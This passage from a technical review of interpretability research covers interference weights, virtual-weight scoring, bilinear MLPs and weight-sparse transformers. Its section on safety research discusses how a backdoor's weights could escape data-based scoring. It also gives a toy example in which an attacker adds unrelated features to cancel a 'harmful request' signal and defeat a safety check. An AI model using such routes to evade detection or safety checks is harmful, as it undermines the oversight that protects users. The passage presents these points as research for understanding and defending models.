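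However, the same table could describe suppression that the network needs. Suppose the task were to output each feature's strength minus half the strengths of the other two, or zero if the result is negative. These weights would then give the right answer on every input, and removing a −0.5 would cause errors. So we can't tell from the weights alone whether the −0.5 entries are interference, because that depends on the task and the data.

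### Toy models with more features

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied larger networks of this kind in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note in which they ask readers to place low confidence in its claims. They started from the toy model of Elhage and colleagues (2022), which compresses features into a shorter vector h = Wx and recovers them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Elhage and colleagues studied how the features are arranged, whereas Olah and colleagues treated the network as a set of tiny circuits, each of which copies one feature to its output, and studied the matrix of virtual weights, WᵀW.

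Their first model has 100 features, each present 2% of the time, in 20 dimensions. They trained two copies from different random seeds and compared the weights. The copying weights, which are the real ones, were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. They had stopped training early to make the result look more like an actual language model. With full training, the real weights agreed perfectly between copies, but the interference weights still didn't. Agreement between seeds is thus a sign that a weight is real, but checking for it in a language model requires training a second one and matching its latents to the first model's.

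Sorting by size would have worked fairly well in that model, but it works less well in real ones. In the one-layer language model of Bricken and colleagues, a feature for base64 text (data encoded as letters and digits) had real and spurious connections of similar size. To reproduce this overlap, Olah and colleagues trained a second toy model to imitate a larger sparse network, y = ReLU(Ax + v). The toy model represents 128 features in 16 dimensions. The features form eight groups of 16, and each feature influences about 10% of the outputs in its own group and none outside it, so on average about 205 of the 16,384 possible connections are real. The toy model has only 4,096 weights to produce all 16,384 virtual weights, and the real and interfering virtual weights overlapped strongly in size.

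Olah and colleagues had to search for a setting with this overlap, and the pattern disappeared when they trained the model to convergence. The second model therefore shows that weight superposition can make a weight's size useless as a guide, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. When Arora, Acharya and colleagues rebuilt this model in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), they had to freeze the first of its two matrices to reproduce the patterns reliably.

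Some of the largest virtual weights may connect unrelated features. Olah and colleagues trained another toy model on two sets of 100 features, with only one set in use on any input. The weights between the two sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. Training doesn't penalize a negative weight between features that never occur together, because it only pushes an output that should be zero further below zero.

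Features that often occur together can also overlap usefully. If "snow" usually appears with "winter", a positive overlap lets each feature strengthen the other's signal, usually correctly. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) therefore argues that it is a mistake to treat all interference as noise. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) proposes a measure that combines the overlap between directions with statistics on how the features are used. The measure is meant to separate helpful interactions from harmful ones, and frequent weak interactions from rare strong ones. In both papers, as in the three-feature example, the angle between two directions doesn't determine whether their overlap is harmful.

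### Two definitions

Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of an interference weight. The first defines interference as the difference between an observed weight and its ideal value, roughly the value it would have if the model had enough room to train every connection separately. The second classifies each whole weight by how removing it affects the loss. The weight is real if the loss gets worse, and it is interference if the loss stays the same or improves.

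When the task is to recover A, B and C, the −0.5 entries count as interference under both definitions. The definitions differ on, for example, a weight of 0.5 whose ideal value is 0.8. It contains −0.3 of interference under the first definition but is entirely real under the second, because the network does better with it than without it. Weights smaller than their ideal values occur in the toy models.

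Neither definition is practical for a large model, because ten million latents form 10^14 pairs. The first would require training a weight for every pair, and the second would require testing each pair separately. This is why Anthropic's researchers turned to graphs of single prompts, such as those of Ameisen and colleagues. Such a graph includes only the latents active on its prompt, so it leaves out most of the interference. But it explains the model's behaviour only on that prompt, while people who study weights hope to explain it on all prompts.

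### One weight for two features

Several real connections can also share one weight. Olah and colleagues describe a network that doubles two features stored in a single dimension. The features point in opposite directions, so A at strength 3 is stored as 3 and B at strength 3 as −3. A single weight of 2 turns these into 6 and −6. One output keeps only positive values, which gives the doubled A, and the other flips the sign first, which gives the doubled B.

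In this example, each circuit needs a weight of 2, and the weight they share is also 2, not the sum of 4. Olah and colleagues suggest that a small network's weights may behave more like the maximum of what its circuits need than the sum, apart from complications with signs. This is a problem for methods that split a model's parameters into parts that add up to the original.

We can treat the shared weight here as a single part that multiplies by two only because the two directions are exactly opposite. At other angles, the circuits only partly share their weights and need different values, as in the second toy model.

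The example also shows why a single weight can be a poor unit of meaning. The 2 doubles A on some inputs and B on others, so changing it to 3 to triple A would also triple B. For the same reason, a rank-one piece of a matrix can have several unrelated uses.

Shared weights may also rule out using compressed sensing, a family of techniques for recovering a long list of mostly zero numbers from a few measurements, to find the real weights. There are few real weights among the many possible connections, so the list would be mostly zeros. But the techniques also need each measurement to be a weighted sum of the unknown numbers, and a shared weight may not be one.

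### Cheap scores for sorting weights

Olah and colleagues tested four cheaper ways to pick out the real weights of their second toy model. They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. In the formulas below, U is the virtual weight, x the activation at its source, y the activation at its target, and E an average over the data:

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Size | U |
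| Frequency | share of inputs on which x and y are both active |
| Expected residual attribution (ERA) | U × E[x, counted only where y is active] |
| Target-weighted ERA (TWERA) | U × E[xy] / E[y] |

In the three-feature network, each feature has a weight of 1 to itself and −0.5 to the others, so the real weights are only twice as large as the interference weights. If each feature is present on 1% of inputs at strength 1, independently of the others, the ERA of a real weight is about 0.01. An interference weight's source and target are active together on only about one input in 10,000, so its ERA is about −0.00005, roughly 200 times smaller in magnitude.

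ERA can miss a connection that keeps its target inactive. The target is inactive whenever the connection matters, so ERA attributes nothing to the connection.

Olah and colleagues found the easily computed scores more promising when they measured how much of the real weights' benefit a score recovered rather than how many of those weights it identified. Real weights vary greatly in importance, so missing a few minor ones does little harm.

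In the Stanford replication, scores learned by gradient descent did far better than all four. The method repeatedly chooses a random number of weights to keep, partly switches off the others, and adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. Because it tests many weights at once, it can account for interactions that removing one weight at a time can miss. Keeping only the weights with the highest scores gave a lower loss than the full model, which is direct evidence that some of the other weights were increasing the loss.

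Of all these scores, only size needs no data, and Olah and colleagues built the second toy model so that size would fail.

### Interference in a language model

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had already shown signs of interference. Many of its virtual weights went unused over millions of tokens because the latents at their two ends were never active together. This isn't proof of interference, since a strong negative weight may itself stop two latents from being active together. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for better evidence in a transformer small enough to test thoroughly.

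Their model has one layer, a residual stream of 256 dimensions, four attention heads and 1,024 MLP neurons. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, and it accepts up to 1,024 at a time. They trained it on English text and computer code and left out layer normalisation, so that every path through the model is a fixed product of matrices. They then replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 latents and worked out all the virtual weights:

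| From | To | Route | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token or position | Output score | Direct | 21 million |
| Token or position | Latent | Direct | 21 million |
| Latent | Output score | Direct | 17 million |
| Token or position | Output score | Through each of four heads | 84 million |
| Token or position | Latent | Through each of four heads | 84 million |
| Two tokens or positions | Attention score | Query and key matrices of four heads | 105 million |

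This expands 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. With a correction for the transcoder's errors, the expanded model gives the same outputs as the original.

The training data includes some academic titles in capitals, and the model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to an output token is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight makes a prediction worse whenever it affects one.

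The model gets the word right because several contributions add up. The direct path scores " Mrs" highest, the attention path "ely" and the MLP path "ATION", but all three give "E" a fairly high score, so "E" has the highest total. Someone who looked only at each path's top choice would see three wrong answers and no obvious reason for the right one.

The "utions" weight connects an input token to an output token without passing through the transcoder, so a badly trained dictionary can't explain it. As far as Turner and colleagues know, this weight is the first interference weight anyone has identified in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss.

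### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. They estimate it with the formula

fisher(w) = ½ E[Var_p(a)] = ½ E[aᵀFa], where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

Here p is the list of the model's probabilities for the possible next tokens, and a is the list of amounts that the weight adds to their output scores. Var_p(a) is the variance of those amounts, with each token counted in proportion to its probability. If a weight adds the same amount to every score, the prediction doesn't change and the variance is correctly zero. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the probabilities are to small changes in the scores.

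The result approximates the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the weight, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is in nats, the same unit as the model's loss. Every weight therefore gets a score on the same scale, wherever it is in the model.

For a weight w that affects only the score of token j, the formula becomes ½ w² E[s² p_j(1 − p_j)], where s is the activation at the weight's source. With s = 1, a weight of 0.5 towards a token with 30% probability gives ½ × 0.25 × 0.21, or about 0.026. A weight of 1 towards a token with 0.001% probability gives 0.000005. The second weight is twice as large but matters about 5,000 times less, because the rest of the model has already made its token very unlikely, as it has with "utions".

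Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, as in Olah and colleagues' second definition. For weights that lead directly to an output score, an exact formula lets us calculate it with little compute. Removing the weight changes the loss by log(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))), plus sw if token j is the actual next token.

Suppose sw is 1 and the model gives token j a probability of 0.1%. When another token comes next, removing the weight lowers the loss by about 0.0006. When j comes next, removing it raises the loss by almost 1. The weight is therefore helpful if j comes next more often than about once in 1,600 cases. This is why telling helpful weights from harmful ones takes so much data. Turner and colleagues used 537 million tokens to measure the effectiveness of every weight and a billion to measure the helpfulness of samples of weights.

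The "utions" weight was harmful, and about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Those top weights all lead to plausible continuations in capitals, with "T" ranked first and "E" second.

But large weights aren't always misleading. One latent responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights promote the East Asian full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. These weights are quite helpful. Another latent responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, yet its largest weights promote tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves these weights down the list, but some harmful weights stay mixed in with the helpful ones.

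### The newline latent

In a more complicated case, a latent is strongly active only on newlines, mostly in repeated blocks of declarations in languages such as Java. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, and its weight from the newline token is small, so someone reading the weights might conclude that it responds to a token's position rather than its identity.

The position weights are misleading because position information also reaches the latent through the attention heads, and the two contributions almost cancel out. Their sum is at most about 30% of what the latent needs to become active.

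The latent's main positive input comes from attention to earlier tokens that are typical of code, such as "public". The latent receives similar amounts of this input on newlines and on other whitespace tokens. But the other whitespace tokens have strong negative weights to the latent, which keep it inactive. The latent is active on newlines largely because newlines lack this suppression.

The weights that most affect this latent include the negative ones from whitespace. ERA would miss much of their importance, because the latent is off when these weights suppress it. Turner and colleagues avoid this by calculating what the latent's activation would be without each weight, so their method also counts a weight's effect when it keeps the latent off.

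### Too many helpful weights

If interference were the only obstacle to reading the weights, removing it should leave a small set of meaningful connections. Turner and colleagues tested this by removing the least effective weights from the expanded model and measuring the loss on new text:

| Virtual weights removed | Virtual weights left | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
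| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 nats |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 nats |

An increase of 0.07 nats means the probability of the correct token falls by about 7% on average. Removing the smallest weights instead did far more damage at every level. But even when effectiveness scores were used to choose which weights to remove, cutting the expanded model to 1% of its weights, roughly the number of parameters in the original, seriously reduced performance.

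Nearly all of the most effective weights are helpful. In a sample of 1,111 weights from all six families, the most effective helpful weight in each family scored at least ten times higher than any harmful one. Among less effective weights, effectiveness can't separate the helpful from the harmful.

There are also far more helpful weights than anyone could read. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, which would mean about 158 million in the whole model. Many of these are too weak to distinguish from zero, but without them there would still be tens of millions, many times more than the 2.9 million parameters.

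Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the virtual weights account for 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6% for 99%. But 2.4% is still 8 million weights in a one-layer model. The estimate also adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing millions together could have a different effect.

These numbers are less paradoxical than they look, because each parameter contributes to many virtual weights. The expansion therefore repeats the same information many times, and the model did not learn each of the millions of helpful weights independently.

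Turner and colleagues therefore doubt that a better score would help much, and suspect that the units are wrong. The model may treat tokens in groups, such as languages or parts of speech. Suppose each of 500 word-ending tokens raises the probability of each of 500 word-beginning tokens. Connecting the tokens individually takes 250,000 weights, but connecting them through a single "end of word" unit takes only 1,000. In a well-chosen set of units, nearly all the virtual weights would be ineffective or harmful, and the few others would be worth interpreting. Effectiveness and helpfulness could at least help researchers recognise such a set.

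A better set of units would have to be meaningful and describe the model with few weights. The original parameters are already a compact description of the model, but nobody can read them.

The units in this study have other flaws. Several of the transcoder's latents respond to unrelated things, and the attention heads probably do too. Even with a perfect set of units, tokens would still compete for attention. The expanded model is also only a tool for analysis. Nobody can delete a single virtual weight from the real transformer, because changing the parameters behind it would change many other virtual weights.

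The two scores also take too much compute to calculate for the largest models, except for weights that lead directly to an output. Turner and colleagues think that scores that need less compute, such as ERA and TWERA, will still be needed there.

### Whether safety research can ignore interference

The need for data weakens one of the main arguments for studying weights, which is that they cover inputs nobody has tried. About 16 million of the virtual weights had an effectiveness of exactly zero over the 537 million tokens. Many of them are probably harmless leftovers, but a backdoor's weights would also score zero if its trigger never appeared in the text.

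Effectiveness is otherwise quite sensitive to rare events. A weight with an estimated effect of half a nat on one of those tokens, and zero on all the others, would have survived the removal of 85% of the weights. The danger is that effectiveness can miss effects that occur only in contexts absent from the data.

Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably ignore interference weights, since the model gains nothing from them. But they aren't fully convinced, and they say the claim needs serious scrutiny. They suggest that the possibility of a global explanation of a model's mechanisms may depend on this claim.

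One reason for doubt is that interference may help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that interference stays manageable on natural inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can combine features in ways that natural data never does. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) adds that the unwanted activations then become inputs to the next layer, where the attacker can exploit superposition again.

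The three-feature network shows how this could defeat a safety check. Suppose C means that a request is harmful, while A and B are unrelated to harm. An attacker who adds A and B to a harmful request, each at strength 1, reduces the output for C to 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If neither A nor B occurs with C in ordinary text, removing the weights from A and B to C would not change the loss. Both weights would therefore count as interference under the second definition, even though the attack depends on them.

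Researchers can reasonably ignore such weights when studying what a model has learned to do, but not when studying what an attacker could make it do. Adding known attacks to the data would raise the effectiveness of the weights those attacks exploit, but it wouldn't help with undiscovered attacks.

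## Can models be built so that their weights are readable?

An ordinary model's weights are hard to read mostly because of superposition and activation functions. Developers could avoid some of this difficulty by training a different kind of model. A bilinear MLP has no activation function, and a weight-sparse transformer has so few connections that little interference can occur.

### A layer that multiplies

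Many newer language models use a kind of MLP layer called a gated linear unit (GLU). It multiplies the residual stream vector x by two input matrices, W and V, applies an activation function to one of the results, and multiplies the two results entry by entry. An output matrix maps these products back into the stream. A bilinear MLP is the same layer without the activation function. Lee Sharkey suggested in 2023 that removing it would make the layer easier to interpret, and Pearce, Dooms and colleagues developed the idea into a method in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024). A precursor, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), was motivated by SAEs' dependence on data and by doubts about how they behave on unfamiliar inputs.

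If w and v are a neuron's rows in W and V, the neuron outputs (w · x)(v · x). This product expands into a sum over all pairs of inputs, where the pair x_i and x_j has the coefficient w_i v_j. These coefficients form the neuron's interaction matrix. The layer's output along a given direction is a weighted sum of many neurons' outputs, and its interaction matrix Q is the sum of their matrices with the same weights. That output equals xᵀQx, a quadratic form. The formula is the same for every input because no neuron switches on or off.

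Since x_i x_j equals x_j x_i, only the sum of the two matching entries of Q affects the output. We can therefore replace both entries with their average, which makes Q symmetric. A symmetric matrix has eigenvectors at right angles to one another and real eigenvalues, so the output becomes

xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + …,

where each e is an eigenvector of length one and each λ is its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector reads one direction and contributes the square of what it reads, multiplied by its eigenvalue. The eigenvectors don't interact, so their contributions simply add up.

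Take a neuron that multiplies two inputs, with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), so that its output is x₁x₂. Its interaction matrix has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the symmetric version has rows (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0). Multiplying that matrix by (1, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.5. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (−0.5, 0.5), so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue −0.5. After scaling both directions to length one, we get

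x₁x₂ = 0.5 × (x₁ + x₂)²/2 − 0.5 × (x₁ − x₂)²/2.

| Input | Contribution of (1, 1) | Contribution of (1, −1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (3, 1) | 4 | −1 | 3 |

The two contributions cancel when only one input is present, but the positive one is larger when both are present. Two eigenvalues of similar size and opposite sign therefore suggest that a layer responds to the two inputs together and not to either one alone.

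### Digits and clothes

Pearce and colleagues first applied the method to small image classifiers with one bilinear layer. One recognises handwritten digits, so it already has an output direction for each digit. They computed the eigenvectors for each digit from the weights and displayed them as images. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors match its horizontal top stroke at slightly different positions, and the next two match the bottom part. The negative eigenvectors mostly match shapes that rule out a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. In a clothing classifier, the eigenvectors match edges such as the gap between trouser legs.

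Each digit has 512 eigenvalues, but only a small fraction are large enough to matter. Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors from different training runs had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9.

Pearce and colleagues tested the method on a public challenge with a known answer, in which contestants had to work out a classifier's hidden rule. The classifier outputs "true" if an image resembles one particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative. Earlier solvers had needed the training data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear classifier on the same task and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector matched the target image. But the task suits the method unusually well, because squaring gives the same result for an image and its negative. The researchers also couldn't apply the method to the challenge's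 original network, which wasn't bilinear.

In a better demonstration, though a small one, Pearce and colleagues found a classifier's failure directly from its weights, before anyone had tried an input that caused it. The classifier had overfitted its training images, and its eigenvectors showed that it relied on pixels near the edge of the image that were active in fewer than 1% of samples. From the weights alone, they built a faint pattern of such pixels that could be added to any image. This pattern made the classifier misread images as a chosen digit more often than a shuffled version did.

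### Directions borrowed from an SAE

The middle layers of a language model have no output directions as obvious as the one for "5". Pearce and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs of the bilinear layers and used the latents as directions. In a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, one output latent is active on words such as "not" and "never" and promotes words such as "good".

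The interaction matrix shows how the layer computes this latent. Its largest entries pair latents for negation with latents that promote negative words, and either kind alone has almost no effect. If the text so far suggests "bad" and the current word is "not", the layer promotes "good" instead. Two eigenvalues stand out, 0.62 and −0.66, much like the pair in the multiplication example. An estimate from these two eigenvectors alone correlates at 0.66 with the latent's actual activation, and at 0.76 on inputs where the latent is active. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit.

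They also tested the output latents of three models with up to 335 million parameters. A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and with two, most latents reached at least 0.75. However, the result depends heavily on the SAE. When they trained one SAE 16 times longer on the same model, with its weights unchanged, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the SAE's reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. A bilinear layer can be decomposed exactly for any given direction, but whether the decomposition looks simple depends on the direction, and here the directions came from activations.

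Dropping the activation function doesn't remove superposition either. The eigenvectors for one output have to be at right angles to each other, like singular vectors, so they may combine features when many features matter to that output. Pearce and colleagues don't guarantee that each eigenvector has a single meaning.

Stacked layers are also much harder to read than a single layer. Two stacked bilinear layers multiply up to four inputs together. With 512 inputs, a table of every group of four has about 69 billion entries for each output, counting duplicates. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) avoids writing out such tables by treating a deep network as a chain of smaller ones. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) extends the approach to transformers whose attention also consists only of sums and products. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026)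 describes how to rewrite a whole ordinary transformer as one such table, but the table is different for every input, so it describes the model's computation on that input rather than its weights.

### A small loss of accuracy

Bilinear layers cost little in performance, at least in small models. Pearce and colleagues compared them with two common GLUs, called ReGLU and SwiGLU after their activation functions, in a six-layer language model:

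| Final loss (lower is better) | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of training data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU needed 6% less data to reach the bilinear model's loss, but the bilinear layer is faster to compute, which made up for nearly all of the difference. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025), however, reports that bilinear layers perform worse than the best GLUs in some settings, and proposes an activation function meant to close the gap while keeping the weights readable.

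Developers may not have to train a bilinear model from scratch. SwiGLU's activation function is x × sigmoid(βx), with β usually set to 1. At β = 0 it becomes x/2, which is linear, so the layer is bilinear. Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered β to zero in TinyLlama, an ordinary language model with 1.1 billion parameters, over 120 million tokens of further training. After another 280 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy with the same extra training and the usual β. This means the correct token was about 5% less probable on average, and the gap was still shrinking.

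### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made a much larger change to training in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share of weights they kept shrank gradually over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also limited most activations inside the layers, keeping one in four. They made the models wider, without adding nonzero weights, to give them more flexibility.

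Each neuron in a sparse model takes input from only a few channels, the individual entries of the residual stream vector. A single channel is therefore more likely to have a meaning than in an ordinary transformer, where the whole stream can be rotated, with the weights adjusted to match, without changing the model's behaviour. In a sparse model, a rotation would make most of the zero weights nonzero, so training favours a particular set of axes.

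Leo Gao writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that weight sparsity is a straightforward way to be sure a model has no interference weights, but that it comes at a "terrible cost" in training. He may slightly overstate the guarantee, since Gao and colleagues found that some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

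To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. For example, it has to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, or follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable holds a set and "+=" if it holds a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. A circuit is made of nodes, which are single neurons, single entries of an attention head's queries, keys or values, and the points where a layer reads or writes one channel. An algorithm learned an on/off switch for every node, with a reward for accuracy and a penalty for each node left on. Nodes that were off were fixed at their average activation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, or roughly an 86% probability for the right token.

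Gao and colleagues counted each circuit's edges (the nonzero weights between its nodes) and averaged this count over the tasks. Circuits in a sparse model had about 16 times fewer edges than circuits in a dense model (one with mostly nonzero weights) that predicted the training data equally well. When they ablated a circuit and left the rest of the sparse model intact, the model did very badly on that circuit's task.

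Counting edges favours sparse models, because nearly every possible connection in a dense model is an edge. Ten neurons and ten channels have 100 edges between them in a dense model, but perhaps only a few in a sparse one. Drori's replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), counted nodes instead, in models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of the three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models did better than the dense one, and by a smaller margin.

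### Closing a quotation mark

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps. At the opening quotation mark, two neurons in the first MLP layer write two signals to the residual stream:

| Token | "This is a quotation mark" | "Which kind it is" |
|---|---|---|
| Opening double quote | positive | positive |
| Opening single quote | positive | negative |
| Most other tokens | near zero | near zero |

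Ten layers later, an attention head uses the signal in the middle column as its key and the signal in the right column as its value. At the end of the string, the head's query is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening quotation mark, whether it is single or double. The head then copies that mark's value, which raises the score of a closing double quote if it is positive and a closing single quote if it is negative.

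The circuit's four components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit. Gao and colleagues think someone could find a circuit this small from the weights without having the task in mind. They are less hopeful about two other circuits they studied, whose components have 100 and about 1,500 edges. Each circuit took a researcher about a day of work, and the team had chosen the three tasks because their circuits looked simple.

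One of these larger circuits decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head computes the average number of opening brackets per token so far, and a later head checks whether this average is above a threshold. This works on short lists, where two brackets in ten tokens give 0.2 and one gives 0.1, but two brackets in 50 tokens give only 0.04. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, even without any pruning. They also made it close a simple list twice by putting an extra opening bracket in a comment above the list. These are stronger tests of the explanation than a low loss on the original task, because they use inputs that played no part in finding it.

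Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Much of this inefficiency comes from graphics chips, which get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers and work poorly when the few nonzero weights are scattered. Making a model sparser also makes it less capable. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights is more capable and easier to read, but the team struggled to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists the limit on size and the extra compute as open problems.

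### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Drori found that pruning can produce a circuit the original model doesn't use. In one test, Drori used a pruning algorithm to search for a circuit that predicts "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The task is nonsense, but the algorithm found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was correct more than 95% of the time. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes.

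Other circuits gave the right answers but computed them differently from the full model. In the full model, one head attended strongly to the name when choosing a pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same head spread its attention evenly over all the tokens and still worked, because the only values left in the circuit were large on names and tiny elsewhere. Some nodes also changed meaning, including one that responded to male names in the full model but to female names after pruning.

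Drori also tested the pruned circuits on sentences in which both names have the same gender. The task is to predict the pronoun for the first name, such as "him" for Leo after "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged". The pruning data always contained one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. That rule fails on same-gender sentences. The full model got 81% of them right, but many of the pruned circuits got nearly all of them wrong.

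Drori set the nodes left out of a circuit to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average activations, which Drori suspects would have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues admit that their circuits would fail stricter tests, such as replacing an irrelevant node's activation with one from any other text. A researcher who works on splitting weights into parts suggested removing random combinations of nodes, or combinations chosen to be difficult for the circuit, so that it can't depend on one convenient set of removals. Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, and that the results provide little evidence about whether sparse training itself is a good idea.

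### One weight over the whole training distribution

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether each weight in a sparse model has one meaning everywhere, a test that needs no pruned circuit. They sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of two sparse and two dense models. They set each weight to zero in turn, ran the model over a body of text, and found the tokens where its predictions changed most. A language model read the passages containing those tokens and wrote up to 100 short Python functions for each weight, each a guess at when the weight matters. For example, one guess was that the weight matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

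They scored each guessed function by switching the weight on only at the tokens it selects, and then only at all the other tokens. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. With the weight on only at the selected tokens, the loss rises by 0.0001, so those tokens account for 90% of the weight's effect. With it on only at the other tokens, the loss rises by 0.0008, so they account for 20%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best function scores at least 0.75 and selects no more than half of all tokens. A function that selected half the tokens at random would score about 0.5.

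The best of 100 guesses may fit one text by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested it again on new text. Their strictest measure uses ten further samples and requires the average score to pass reliably:

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
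| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The figures exclude weights that are exactly zero. The conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, as in the middle column. The strictest column separates sparse and dense models much better, but in that column at least 85% of the sparse models' nonzero weights have no explanation that passes. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects on the loss passed.

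The most useful comparison is between the two models trained on simple stories, because they have the same architecture. But we expect single weights in a dense model to score poorly, because each one connects a neuron to an arbitrary axis of the residual stream. The dense model's low scores don't rule out readable weights in a better set of directions.

Using a different language model to write the functions changed the shares by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The functions also can't easily express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best function that used only the current token scored −0.98, but one that could use tokens up to eight positions back scored 0.83. Some weights may therefore fail because of limits in the functions. Even a weight that passes is only partly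 explained, because its function predicts when the weight matters but not what it contributes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also tested the functions only on text similar to the training data.

### Learning about ordinary models from unusual ones

Even a complete explanation of a sparse model might not apply to the models people use. A model trained under a severe limit on connections might learn methods that a dense model would never learn. Gao and colleagues think it is plausible that some kinds of circuit appear in both sparse and dense models. They hope to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, so that researchers know what to look for in larger ones.

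Preliminary evidence comes from comparing the models' losses on individual tokens. The correlation between a sparse and a dense model was 0.93, almost the same as the 0.94 between two dense models with different random seeds. But some tokens are hard for any model because the text gives few clues to them, so two models could agree on which tokens are hard and still use different methods.

Gao and colleagues respond more directly by training a sparse model to work alongside an existing dense one. They add a "bridge" before every attention block and MLP layer to translate activations between the two models in both directions. They train the bridges and the sparse model together so that a forward pass can start in one model, switch to the other at a bridge, and still produce the dense model's predictions.

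They tested this on two four-layer models, using a string that opened with a double quote. They changed the sparse model's signal for the kind of quotation mark to "single", translated the change through the bridge, and applied it to the dense model, whose probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. A similar edit, meant to make the model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect.

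The edits suggest that both models represent the type of quotation mark, but not that they compute or use it in the same way. Gao and colleagues point out that each bridge can be viewed as an SAE. On this view, the sparse model is a learned approximation of the dense one, just as a transcoder approximates an MLP layer, and it could produce the same outputs through different computations. The sparse model's weights may be much easier to read than a transcoder's, but researchers would still have to show that those weights describe the dense model. Because imitating a leading model on all its training data would take too much compute, Gao and colleagues suggest building bridged models for one important behaviour at a time, such as deception or refusal.

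Sparse models can be useful even if they don't resemble dense ones, because researchers who know a model's circuits can check other tools against them. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) does this with SAEs. Ordinary models may need less change to be readable than researchers building sparse models assume, since Arora and colleagues found fairly small circuits in the neurons of an unmodified Llama model.

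The objection is weaker for bilinear models, because developers could realistically release one and then study the same model that people use. They could even release a converted TinyLlama in place of the original. But its features would still overlap, and researchers would still have to find the right directions before they could learn much from the eigenvectors.

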